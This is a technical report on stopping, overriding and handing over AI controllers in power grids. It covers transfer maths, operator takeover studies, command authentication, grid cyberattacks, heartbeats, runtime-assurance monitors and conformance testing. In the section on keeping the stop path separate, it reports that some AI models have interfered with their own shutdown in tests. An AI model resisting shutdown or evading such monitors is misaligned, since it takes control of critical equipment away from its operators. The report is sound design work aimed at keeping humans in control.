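The error is the target voltage minus the measured voltage, here 120 − 122 = −2 V. K is a fixed gain of 50 kvar per volt. The controller also keeps a running total, I, which grows while an error persists. A negative output means absorbing reactive power.

If the fallback has been idle, I is zero, and its first output is:

50 × (−2) + 0 = −100 kvar

The inverter suddenly absorbs 400 kvar less. If each kvar changes the feeder's voltage by 0.0125 V, the voltage jumps by 5 V to 127 V, which is over the limit. The fallback would soon correct this, but sensitive equipment might disconnect first.

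For a bumpless transfer, the fallback calculates the value of I that reproduces the AI's last output:

I = last output − K × error = −500 − (−100) = −400 kvar

Its first output is then −100 − 400 = −500 kvar, and the voltage stays at 122 V. If I changes by 5 kvar a second for each volt of error, the next output is about −510 kvar, and the voltage starts to move gently towards the target.

The fallback needs the AI's last output for this calculation, so the common interface has to supply it continuously. If the AI fails without warning, the fallback can use the inverter's own meter.

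Handing control back to an AI is harder, because a learned component may have no single number, like I, to set. Software can instead add a temporary correction to the AI's output. If the AI outputs −650 kvar while the inverter is at −500, the software adds 150 kvar and reduces this correction to zero over 60 seconds. The inverter's output then changes by 2.5 kvar a second instead of jumping.

Smooth transfer is the wrong choice when the last output was the mistake, and holding the last value in blocked mode can be wrong for the same reason. The dispatcher should be able to choose between continuing from the last output and moving to a specified value at a safe rate.

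### How well people take over

The incoming controller may also be a person, who can't copy a number into memory. Few published studies seem to measure how well grid dispatchers take over from AI, so the most useful evidence comes from driving and medicine.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and took longer when they were doing another task. An interface designed around the average driver would hand over control too early for many people. A dispatcher may need much longer than a driver, who can see the road, because the dispatcher has to understand the state of 40 feeders.

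Skills can also fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors and 1,443 patients at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, but it lends some weight to the warning from CISA and its partners about manual skills.

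Over-reliance showed up more clearly in an experiment. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%. A dispatcher who trusts the AI this much may never use the override.

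The layout of the controls matters too. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a single-line printer delivered updates too slowly for operators to act on them, and the collision of the USS John S. McCain, a warship whose touchscreen menus obscured the steering and throttle controls. The paper proposes physical switches and knobs that move as the automation changes its settings, like the motorised sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk. A dispatcher who grabbed such a knob would start from the AI's current output, so the handover itself would not cause a sudden change (bumpless transfer). The idea is appealing but so far rests on past accidents and early prototypes, without measurements of how operators perform.

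Utilities can reduce these problems with practice. Dispatchers could run a few feeders by hand for one shift a month while the AI calculates in blocked mode, then compare the results. The utility would lose a little efficiency on those shifts but would learn how long a takeover takes, which is hard to estimate from studies of drivers.

### Override powers for cities and residents

Dispatchers and engineers are not the only people with a stake in what an AI controller does. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes three levels of override:

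| Who | Grounds | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or equipment | 4 hours |
| City official | Unfairness, poor accessibility or poor service beyond agreed thresholds | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Serious, lasting or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident could file a request, and each override would lead to a fallback that engineers had already tested. Mushkani simulated the effect in three settings:

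| Setting | Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Unserved energy, customers with medical or accessibility needs | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Power shortage | Unserved energy, other customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Community centre | Hours of discomfort for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
| Community centre | Energy used | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic lights | Median wait for pedestrians | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
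| Traffic lights | Mean delay for vehicles | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |

In the power case, the override left the total shortfall at 76.51 MWh but shifted some of it from customers with special needs to the other customers, whose losses more than doubled. Relative to their demand, customers with special needs had lost 5.61 times as much as the others. After the override, they lost 0.69 times as much. Many people would consider this a fair exchange, since a power cut can be far more dangerous for someone who depends on medical equipment.

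All the data was synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any real city. The design also built in much of the result, because the original controller's cost formula put the protected group at a disadvantage and the fallback capped that same disparity. In the power and traffic simulations, the override took effect when a number crossed a threshold, so the results offer little evidence about whether a city official or a civic board would decide wisely or quickly. A utility could get the same benefit by writing the cap into the AI's limits from the start.

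The proposal is still useful for designing the interface, because it shows that an override needs an expiry time, a reason and the name of the body that ordered it. City officials and civic boards probably shouldn't have access to send commands themselves, though. Their decisions take hours or weeks, so they have time to go through the dispatcher, and the utility then has fewer credentials to protect.

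### Proving who sent a command

Ranking senders works only if the device can correctly identify the sender. In IEC 61850, the sender fills in its own category. According to WinCC OA's documentation, the category and identifier come from settings in the client software, so a careless or malicious engineer could label an AI's commands as a dispatcher's.

The related IEC 62351 standards add the missing security. Part 3 requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity with digital certificates, according to IPCOMM. Part 8 covers *role-based access*, which gives each person, automated system or piece of software a role with only the permissions it needs. The device could then check the claimed category against the certificate and reject any command from vendor A's AI that was not in category 6.

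At the hypothetical utility, vendor A's AI might be allowed to set the output of its own batteries within the limits, but not to change the limits. Vendor A's technicians could read the logs and install approved updates. The dispatcher could use all four grades of override, and an auditor would have read-only access.

IEC's *Role-based access control for power system management* (2026) replaces the previous edition of part 8, which IEC withdrew in July 2026. The new edition no longer lists what each role may do to particular IEC 61850 objects and leaves this to separate documents. This makes the roles easier to use with other data models, including a future one for AI. But two vendors that follow different documents could give the same "operator" role different powers. An undated IEC overview lists the conformance tests for role-based access as pending.

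### Attacks through standard protocols and remote access

On 17 and 18 December 2016, attackers struck a substation near Kyiv owned by Ukraine's national power company, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*. MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness* reports that the attack cut power to about a fifth of the city. ESET, a Slovak security company, later analysed malware that it called Industroyer and linked it to the attack, though not with certainty at the time. WeLiveSecurity's *Industroyer* (2017) explains that the malware could operate switches and breakers directly through four standard protocols, including IEC 61850. It didn't need a flaw in the protocols because, according to ESET in a quote from Tripwire's *Industroyer Malware Capable of Causing Significant Harm to Electric Power Systems*, it used them the way their designers intended.

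The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 mostly took control away from operators. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. The attackers got in through remote-access gateways that didn't require a second proof of identity, and many devices behind the gateways still had default passwords. They damaged the units that connected the farms to the grid operators, so the operators could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating.

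CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) also describes an attack on a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile network the two sites shared. They put the plant's controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password, which halted a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. They restored the controllers by resetting them and loading backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which is another reason to store audit records elsewhere.

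A common override command could let a single stolen credential work on every product, but separate proprietary systems offer only limited protection. The Polish attackers damaged equipment from several manufacturers on the same day, using a different method for each. A common interface with compulsory certificates could well be safer than separate products with default passwords.

### False commands and blocked commands

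An attacker can send a false override or block a real one. A false command could switch every battery in vendor A's 300 MW fleet from full discharge to full charge, a swing of 600 MW within seconds. Blocking an override does less harm at first, as happened at the Polish wind farms, because equipment that works properly can carry on without instructions. Blocking becomes dangerous when the AI is already making mistakes and the dispatcher can't stop it. At the heat and power plant, the attackers combined a false stop with a lock that kept staff from undoing it.

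Protecting against false commands can increase the risk of locking out legitimate operators, and vice versa. Strict certificate checks keep out false commands, but an expired certificate could lock out the real dispatcher during an emergency. Looser checks would let the dispatcher in but also make an attack easier.

The best compromise is probably to keep remote checks strict and give staff a local override that needs no network, such as a key switch at each battery site. An attacker would have to visit the sites one by one to misuse it. But the switch must also block automatic commands, which the one in ABB's manual does not. Staff may also need an hour to reach a remote site.

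Remote commands should face stricter checks the more equipment they affect. One dispatcher could override a single battery, while a command to the whole fleet would need a second person's approval and take effect in stages. If the fleet changed by 30 MW every ten seconds, the full 600 MW swing would take more than three minutes, which gives the control room some time to notice a false command and cancel it. The same delay would slow a genuine emergency override, so the utility should test whether that delay is acceptable before it sets the rate.

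## Shutting a controller down while the plant keeps running

An override leaves vendor A's software running, ready to take the batteries back later. Sometimes the dispatcher wants it gone altogether, for example because the vendor has just withdrawn the model as faulty. CISA and its partners want AI to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", which rules out simply pulling the plug. But "off" can mean at least four things. Suppose the whole fleet is discharging 300 MW when the order arrives:

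| Meaning of "off" | Does the AI still calculate? | What the batteries do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the software | No | Depends on how each site handles silence | Sites may react differently |
| Block its commands | Yes | Follow a fallback controller, if there is one | Without a fallback, nothing steers them |
| Freeze the last output | Perhaps | Keep discharging 300 MW | They run empty |
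| Trip the plant | Perhaps | Disconnect in a fraction of a second | The grid loses 300 MW at once |

Batteries storing 600 MWh would run for two hours with their output frozen and then stop as well, so a freeze only delays the trip unless someone follows it up. The DEACTIVATED setting in 3GPP's mobile-network standard ends the AI's calculations but does not determine anything else in this table.

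### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders have a standard vocabulary for stopping. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine) immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled.
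- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

For a battery, category 0 would mean opening the breaker at full output. Category 1 would reduce the output to zero before opening the breaker, and category 2 would reduce it to zero but keep the battery connected. Category 0 depends on the least equipment, but the machine then needs a reset to its initial state, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Category 2 allows a quick restart, but a fault could restart the machine. The European Commission's guide to EU machinery rules therefore requires the control system to monitor a machine stopped with its power on.

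The guide also says that an emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", because the fastest stop isn't always the safest. Some parts may need power afterwards so that they don't fall, and functions such as cooling or dust extraction may have to keep running throughout.

These categories describe the power supply to a machine. The dispatcher often wants the batteries to keep discharging under a different controller, and the categories have no term for this. A stop command for an AI controller therefore needs separate settings for the software and the equipment.

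### When the running equipment holds back a hazard

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses the process plant as the model of a *sequenced shutdown*. A running chemical process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. They might stop the feed of raw material first and keep the coolant flowing until the reaction has died down.

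Perez also recounts the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. A train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above the town, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. Their pressure leaked away, and the hand brakes alone could not hold the train. It rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

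Vendor B's software could be doing a similar job on feeder 12. In the earlier example, it holds the voltage at 122 V by making an inverter absorb 500 kvar of reactive power. If switching the software off also set the inverter's reactive power to zero, the voltage would rise by about 6 V to roughly 128 V, above the 126 V limit. The *safe state*, the condition in which the hazard is acceptably low, is therefore one in which the inverter keeps absorbing reactive power without the AI.

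### Losing 300 MW at once

For vendor A's fleet, the main hazard of an abrupt stop is a fall in the grid's frequency. The heavy rotors of conventional generators turn in step with the grid, and their rotation stores energy. If supply suddenly falls short of demand, the missing power comes out of that rotation at first. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls at an initial rate of:

ΔP × f / (2E)

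ΔP is the lost power, f the frequency and E the stored rotational energy. Suppose the utility runs a 50 Hz island grid with 12,000 MW·s of stored energy, roughly what 3,000 MW of conventional generators might hold. If all the batteries stop at once, the rate is:

300 × 50 / (2 × 12,000) = 0.625 Hz per second

The result is easy to check without the formula. A shortfall of 300 MW takes 300 MW·s from the rotors in the first second, or 2.5% of their stored energy. Because the energy varies with the square of the speed, the speed falls by about half that percentage, or 1.25%, which lowers the frequency from 50 Hz by about 0.625 Hz.

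Many 50 Hz systems start disconnecting customers automatically at around 49 Hz. If no other plant responded, the island's frequency would fall to that level in 1.6 seconds, before the dispatcher had read the first alarm. In practice other plants would respond, but they would have very little time. On a grid with ten times the stored energy, the frequency would fall a tenth as fast, so a large interconnected system could probably lose the fleet without much trouble.

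A 60-second ramp takes away 5 MW each second instead:

| How the fleet stops | Power lost after one second | Rate of fall at that moment | Time to reach 49 Hz if nothing replaces the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 300 MW | 0.625 Hz/s | 1.6 seconds |
| 60-second ramp | 5 MW | 0.010 Hz/s | 14 seconds |
| Five-minute ramp | 1 MW | 0.002 Hz/s | 31 seconds |

The last column shows that a ramp gives other plants more time to replace the lost power, but they still have to add 5 MW every second, or 10% of the island's 3,000 MW in a minute. Hydropower can usually manage that, but many steam plants can't. The dispatcher may do better to let the fallback hold 300 MW until replacement power is ready before starting the ramp.

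A 20 MW site that caught fire could disconnect immediately while the rest of the fleet ramped down, because losing that site alone would lower the grid frequency by only about 0.04 Hz per second.

### A shutdown, step by step

Suppose the fleet consists of 15 sites of 20 MW each, replacement power is ready, and the dispatcher orders a 60-second ramp at 19:02. The shutdown could go like this:

| Time | Step | What happens |
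|---|---|---|
| 19:02:00 | Command | The control room sends the stop to all 15 sites |
| 19:02:01 | Acknowledgement | 14 sites accept it; site 9 does not answer |
| 19:02:01 | Commands blocked | The 14 sites reject new orders from the AI and delete those in the queue |
| 19:02:01 | Fallback engaged | A simple local controller takes over at 20 MW and starts the ramp |
| 19:03:05 | State confirmed | Meters at the 14 sites read zero |
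| 19:03:10 | Evidence preserved | The utility copies the logs, and the vendor saves the model's internal state |
| Next day or later | Restart | The AI stays locked out until it meets set conditions |

The acknowledgement matters because people who get no reply tend to try something else. Perez describes a 2013 incident at Holland Park station on the London Underground, in which smoke filled a train carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw no response, about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them. Similarly, a dispatcher who got no reply from any site might decide to trip a whole substation. If each site replies individually, the dispatcher knows that only site 9 is out of control and can send someone there.

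Blocking the AI and engaging the fallback have to happen as one atomic operation, like the handovers in the previous section. Blocking must also cover orders the AI has already sent. Perez points out that a halted AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and earlier instructions, and a clean stop has to close each of them. Vendor A's software may have already sent the sites a schedule for the whole evening. It may also have sold power for 19:05, in which case somebody has to withdraw the bid, buy replacement power or pay for the shortfall.

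Confirmation should come from the meters, as in the audit record. The evidence step comes late so that copying files never delays the stop, but it has to come before any restart of the software, because a restart could wipe the model's internal state.

Restarting needs its own rules. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. Aviation regulators can impose stricter conditions. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrective actions each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez notes that the grounding order set no date for the return, and that AI governance has nothing comparable.

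Before vendor A's software regains control, engineers might have to find the cause, check that the new model's hash matches the version they tested, and run the model for a day in blocked mode without trouble. The dispatcher could then hand back one site at a time. If nobody finds the cause, the utility may have to return to an older model and accept somewhat worse trading.

### What the stop command has to carry

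A bare "stop" would leave each vendor to guess most of this. The author's proposal for a standard command has ten parameters:

| Parameter | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Sites 1 to 15 |
| Action on the software | Block commands, keep calculating |
| Action on the equipment | Ramp to a final value, stay connected |
| Final value | 0 MW |
| Ramp time | 60 seconds |
| Fallback controller | Local battery controller, version 3 |
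| Deadlines | Acknowledge in 1 second, finish in 70 |
| If a site misses a deadline | Raise an alarm, leave the decision to the dispatcher |
| Evidence to keep | Last 24 hours of logs, internal state of the model |
| Restart | By the dispatcher only, one site at a time |

The message would also carry the sender's identity and authority, as any override does. Dispatchers shouldn't have to fill in ten fields while alarms are sounding, so each site should store a few ready-made messages, such as "gentle stop" and "fire", that they can call up with one button.

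A site also has to be able to reject a ramp it can't complete. Ramping the whole fleet down from 300 MW over 60 seconds takes 2.5 MWh, and a nearly empty battery can't deliver its share. The site should reply with the longest ramp it can manage, so that the dispatcher knows about the shortfall before the power is lost.

### The heartbeat and its false alarms

A stop command can't reach a site that has lost its connection, and software that has crashed can't report that it has crashed. A *heartbeat* handles both cases. The AI sends each site a short signal at regular intervals, say once a second, and if the signals stop, the site switches to its fallback without waiting for an order. The same idea appears in the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, which Perez quotes. It told drivers who had run over a warning detonator to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

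The heartbeat should come from the part of the software that makes the decisions. If a separate program sends it, the heartbeat can continue for hours after the model has frozen. Including the time of the latest decision in each heartbeat would reveal the freeze.

False trips are the harder problem. Suppose the network loses one signal in 1,000 at random. A site that switched after a single missing signal would switch by mistake about 86 times a day (86,400 signals × 0.001). If it waited for three missing signals in a row, the chance would fall to one in a billion each second, or about one false trip every 32 years. Across 15 sites, that is roughly one every two years, which most utilities could accept.

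Real networks lose signals in bursts, though. A router that takes 20 seconds to restart blocks 20 signals in a row at every site it serves. All 15 sites could then switch to their fallback together, and if that meant disconnecting, the island would lose 300 MW within about a second. An attacker could cause the same loss just by cutting the connection. The Polish wind farms in the previous section kept generating after attackers cut the grid operators off from them, but a badly designed heartbeat rule would have shut them down.

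A staged response is safer. Each site could hold its output for 30 seconds, pass control to the fallback at that output, and begin a slow ramp only if the connection stays down. The sites would start their ramps at different times. A 30-second wait is acceptable for software that decides every five minutes, but Vendor B's voltage control would need a much shorter limit. The standard should therefore fix how a heartbeat works and let each type of controller declare its own timing.

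Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, neither the loss of a network connection nor its re-establishment may lead to a hazard. If a weak link drops out every few minutes, control could pass repeatedly between the AI controller and the fallback. A site should therefore stay on its fallback until the heartbeat has been steady for, say, ten minutes and the dispatcher releases the site.

### Keeping the stop path separate

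Many AI systems seem to have no practical means of being stopped. Perez used two language models to classify reports of AI incidents and found that nothing stopped the AI in about 80% of the 1,213 cases retained for analysis. In cases where an AI that acted physically could in principle have had a stop but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical. The estimate is rough because it relies on news reports and automated classification, but it suggests that buyers can't assume a system has a working stop.

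Process plants have a second system, called a *safety instrumented system*, with sensors, a logic unit and valves. It shuts the process down safely whenever a reading passes a limit that engineers have set in advance. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, they should be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault there can't disable the protection.

A safety system should have its own sensor and valve, separate from those the ordinary controller uses. Suppose a tank is filling and its level sensor sticks at 60%. The ordinary controller keeps pumping. If the safety system reads the same sensor, it won't detect the fault either, and the tank will overflow. With its own sensor and valve, the safety system would close the inlet.

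A separate safety system doesn't help if it is broken. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, and the independent high-level switch failed too. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded. Attackers can also target the safety system. Perez cites Triton, malware built to reprogram a plant's safety controllers. Investigators found it in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

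At the hypothetical utility, the stop path should not rely on vendor A's cloud, login or measurements. The controllers at the battery sites are the natural place to block commands, if the utility controls them and they have their own meters. Perez reports that some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the stop path must not depend on the AI's cooperation. A language model like vendor C's only produces text, which an ordinary program turns into action. The utility can revoke that program's credentials or cut its connection, whatever the model writes.

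Vendor B's product is harder to handle because the AI and its fallback may run on the same small device beside the feeder. If the device hangs, both fail. A separate timer chip could restart the device, or the inverter could follow a simple voltage rule of its own. Either option would cost money on each of 40 feeders, but the inverter's rule is probably the better buy because it still works when the device is dead. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an ISO/IEC technical report, TR 5469, that discusses using non-AI safety functions like these around AI-controlled equipment.

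### Switching while the plant can still recover

A safety instrumented system usually stops the process. On a grid, it is often better to replace the controller before anything has to stop. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for designs that do this. The best known is *Simplex*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a monitor switches control between them.

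The simple controller can rescue the plant from some conditions but not from all. The conditions it can handle form its *recoverable region*, and the monitor has to switch before the plant leaves that region. The switching condition therefore looks ahead:

Switch now if the plant could leave the recoverable region before the simple controller can take over at the next check.

For vendor A's fleet, the recoverable region could be every state with enough stored energy to complete a 60-second ramp, which takes 2.5 MWh from full output. If the monitor checks every ten seconds, the fleet could use another 0.8 MWh before the next check, so the monitor switches when stored energy falls to 3.3 MWh. This leaves more than 99% of the fleet's 600 MWh for the AI to use.

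The cost is higher for voltage. Suppose a bad decision by vendor B's AI could raise the voltage on a feeder by 0.5 V a second. The monitor checks every two seconds, and the fallback needs four more to halt the rise. To stay under 126 V, the monitor has to switch at:

126 − 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 123 V

The AI's target is 120 V, so a 123 V threshold removes half the room between the target and the limit. On sunny afternoons the utility might have to reduce the output of customers' solar panels to stay below 123 V. If the monitor checked every second and the fallback needed only one second, the threshold would rise to 125 V. A faster fallback can therefore improve the AI's performance as well as safety.

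The weak point is the worst-case figure of 0.5 V a second. It has to account for whatever vendor A's batteries might do on the same feeder at the same moment, and it changes whenever staff connect the feeder to a different part of the network. A monitor that relies on last month's network map could therefore switch too late. The monitor also enforces only the limits that engineers have given it, so it would not stop an AI that wastes money within those limits.

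### Google's cooling controller

Google used many of these safeguards in 2018, when it let an AI control the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version, which only made recommendations to managers, had cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators found that the recommendations took too much work to carry out and asked whether the AI could implement them directly.

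*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how cloud software controlled a data centre's cooling. Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the best remaining actions against limits the operators had set. The data centre's own control system then checked them against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.

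Operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to the conventional on-site rules. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao also list constant communication between the cloud and the plant, which resembles a heartbeat, but they give no time limit for a lost connection.

Google gave up some potential savings for this safety by confining the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Savings still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The earlier 40% figure may use a different baseline, so the gap between it and 30% doesn't measure how much the limits reduced savings.

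All of this is the company's own account of a system that had been in place for only a few months, and it omits how often the failover acted and whether it ever failed. Cooling is also an easier test than the island grid, because a data centre takes minutes to warm up, while the grid could be in trouble within two seconds.

The approach has since spread beyond Google. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% from AI control of cooling at two other facilities, in tests with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI controllers for industrial plants. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant divides control between AI and conventional systems in a similar way. Google, however, owned the data centres and developed the AI that controlled their cooling, so it never had to agree with an outside vendor on what "exit" should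 mean.

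## What conformance tests show and what they miss

An operator that buys AI controllers from outside vendors needs evidence that "stop" works the same way in every product. A *conformance test* checks one product against the text of a standard, while an *interoperability test* connects two or more products and checks that they work together. The power sector has no standard for a common stop command for AI controllers, so nobody can run either test on one yet. But engineers have tested IEC 61850 products in both ways for about twenty years, and their results suggest what a test programme for AI controllers would catch.

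### One relay's route to a certificate

IEC writes the standard but does not certify products (IEC guide, 2021). Part 10 of the series (IEC, 2012, second edition, amended 2025) sets out test methods and outline test cases. The IEC 61850 users' group, UCAIug, turns these into detailed procedures, accredits laboratories and publishes the certificates. *IEC 61850: Role of Conformance Testing in Successful Integration* (Udren and Dolezilek, 2006) states that an accredited laboratory must have a certified quality system and be free from commercial pressure that could influence its results. This is stricter than TM Forum's programme, in which companies test their own products.

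Before the test, the vendor declares what its product can do:

| Document | What the vendor declares |
|---|---|
| PICS | The communication services that the product supports |
| MICS | Its data model, including any non-standard items |
| PIXIT | Extra information for the testers, such as how the product behaves where the standard leaves a choice |
| TICS | Which published corrections to the standard it includes |

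*IEC 61850 Edition 2 server conformance test of SEL-851* (Pourebrahim, 2023) reports on tests of a relay that protects feeders. In August 2023, the testing company DNV connected the relay to a small network in Arnhem, the Netherlands, with a simulated control-room client, a switchgear simulator, a clock and an analyser that recorded the messages. The protocol implementation conformance statement (PICS) determined which tests applied, and the relay passed nearly 150 of them.

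Some of the control tests would suit an AI controller almost unchanged. In one, an engineer sets the relay to "local" and sends it a remote command, which it must reject with the correct reason. In another, the client commands a breaker to move while the simulator holds it still, and the relay must report that the command failed.

Other tests compare a relay's behavior with the vendor's own declaration, the PIXIT. If a client orders a closed breaker to close, one relay may accept the command and another may reject it, and both pass if each behaves as its PIXIT specifies. The same applies to how relays handle fast messages that arrive late or twice.

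DNV concluded that the relay "has not been shown to be non-conforming". The double negative is accurate because no laboratory can test every possible sequence of messages. The report also bars third parties, presumably including utilities that buy the relay, from relying on its contents without written agreement.

A certificate covers one version of the firmware. Some certification schemes include *surveillance*, in which an inspector takes products off the market and tests them again. With IEC 61850, the utility has to do much of this work itself, checking after each update whether its equipment still matches the certificate. Digital Substation advises buyers to specify the edition, firmware version, product's role and functions tested in the tender, rather than just writing "shall support IEC 61850". For an AI controller, the tender should also specify the hash of the model.

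### Why two certified products can fail together

Udren and Dolezilek say the probability that two developers will read every point of the standard the same way is "close to zero". Even developers who do may choose different options. *Interoperability Assessment Framework for IEC 61850 Multivendor Digital Substations* describes a laboratory substation that Keppler, Bonetti and colleagues built in Karlsruhe with equipment from SEL, ABB, Siemens Energy and General Electric. One relay let only one client at a time use a given report, so the engineers had to configure a duplicate for each extra client. Another sent changes only when the client requested them. Both designs may well comply with the standard. But at the hypothetical utility, a dispatcher could miss an alarm if vendor B's controller sent alarms only on request while the control-room software waited for the controller to send them.

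Some vendors also use private extensions that put much of their data in a generic node, so engineers need the manual to find out what each item means. Digital Substation adds that some configuration tools lose descriptions and units when they convert files. A limit of 200 MW could then reach the next tool as 200, without the unit.

Each additional edition of the standard adds possible mismatches between devices. Of the 1,650 test records that Digital Substation counted in the certificate registry in March 2026, 805 were for Edition 1, 730 for Edition 2 and 115 for Edition 2.1. UCAIug's *IEC 61850 Certificate* page lists Edition 2 clients that "may be compatible" with newer equipment, which gives little assurance that a stop command would work between them.

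Sometimes neither product is at fault. Keppler and colleagues found that devices kept losing their common time until the laboratory used network switches designed for precise time signals. Other failures came from the tools that configure the devices, and only eight of the 1,650 records cover such tools.

ENTSO-E (2012), which then represented 41 transmission operators in 34 European countries, publicly complained that some vendors' equipment did not work together and that multi-vendor installations were very scarce. Some operators had to replace all of a substation's protection and control equipment to extend it, even when the substation was less than ten years old. ENTSO-E wanted standards committees to stop letting suppliers implement the standard differently, and it called for stronger, unambiguous certification. According to NettedAutomation, an association of the world's 16 largest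 grid operators added its own statement later that year.

### Results from the multi-vendor events

UCAIug has held interoperability events about every two years since 2011. Falk's *The Benefits of the UCA IEC 61850 IOP* describes the 2019 event in detail, and PAC World's *UCAIug IEC 61850 2024 Interoperability Testing* covers the most recent event with published totals. Most of the other figures below come from Digital Substation.

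| Event | Participants | Tests | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2011 | 14 vendors, 37 people | Devices in pairs | No adequate tool for checking configuration files |
| Munich, 2013 | 20 vendors, 93 people | Pairs, first engineering process | 15 issues in client–server communication |
| Brussels, 2015 | 29 vendors, 130 people | Pairs, detailed file exchange | 4 client–server issues, none in fast messages between devices |
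| New Orleans, 2017 | Full list unpublished | First simulated whole substation | No published total |
| Charlotte, 2019 | 25 vendors, about 70 devices | Control centre and substation | 10 of 159 capability files free of errors; 51 other issues; at least 9 faults in standards |
| Online and Milan, 2021–22 | 28 manufacturers, about 80 people | Seven functional tests | Some devices blocked protection after losing the time signal |
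| Online and Birmingham, Alabama, 2023–24 | 130 people, 86 devices or applications | Typical substation bays | More than 120 issues, mostly in configuration files |

The 159 files in 2019 described what each device could do, and engineers needed them to plan the substation. About 94% contained at least one error. UCAIug responded by adding checks of these files to the conformance test.

These figures are not failure rates for certified products. Falk explains that the organisers look for failures and that products can take part without having passed a conformance test. The higher total in 2024 does not mean products got worse, because new and stricter checking rules found most of the issues.

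Other tests succeeded. In 2019, the control centre switched protection devices to "test/blocked" mode, and engineers fed them a simulated fault. As intended, the protection did not operate. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the same mode to try out a new AI model, although a protection relay is much simpler to block. After the Brussels event, ENTSO-E said utilities did not need to wait before deploying the standard.

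Newer equipment is going through a similar process. T&D World's *EPRI Launches DER Interoperability Lab, Working Group* describes an event at which nearly two dozen companies connected solar, battery and other small-scale energy systems. End-to-end control worked across several vendors, but monitoring, security and data exchange were still inconsistent.

### Forty pairings or thirteen tests

A common interface reduces the number of tests, just as it reduces the number of connections. If a market has eight AI controllers and five control-room systems, testing every combination requires 40 tests. Testing each product once against a common reference, such as a simulator that follows the standard exactly, requires 13. When one vendor changes its controller, the laboratory repeats one test instead of five.

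The 13 tests can replace the 40 only if the reference covers everything that matters between two real products, and the events show that it usually doesn't. A sensible programme would run the 13 tests for the whole market and leave each utility to test the pairings it buys. The hypothetical utility has only 12 pairings, so it could test them all.

Neither number covers conflicts between controllers. Eight controllers form 28 pairs, and any pair that shares a feeder could produce the voltage swings from the earlier example. Finding those conflicts requires simulating the feeder with both controllers running.

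### Six layers of tests for an AI controller

The author's proposal below starts with checks that a computer can run in minutes and ends with ones that need a model of the plant:

| Layer | What the tester does | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Checks every message against the standard's schema | No errors |
| Correct response | Sends valid, repeated, unauthorised and impossible stop commands | The response the standard specifies |
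| Stop under load | Sends a stop while the network is flooded and the log is full | Stops within the normal deadline |
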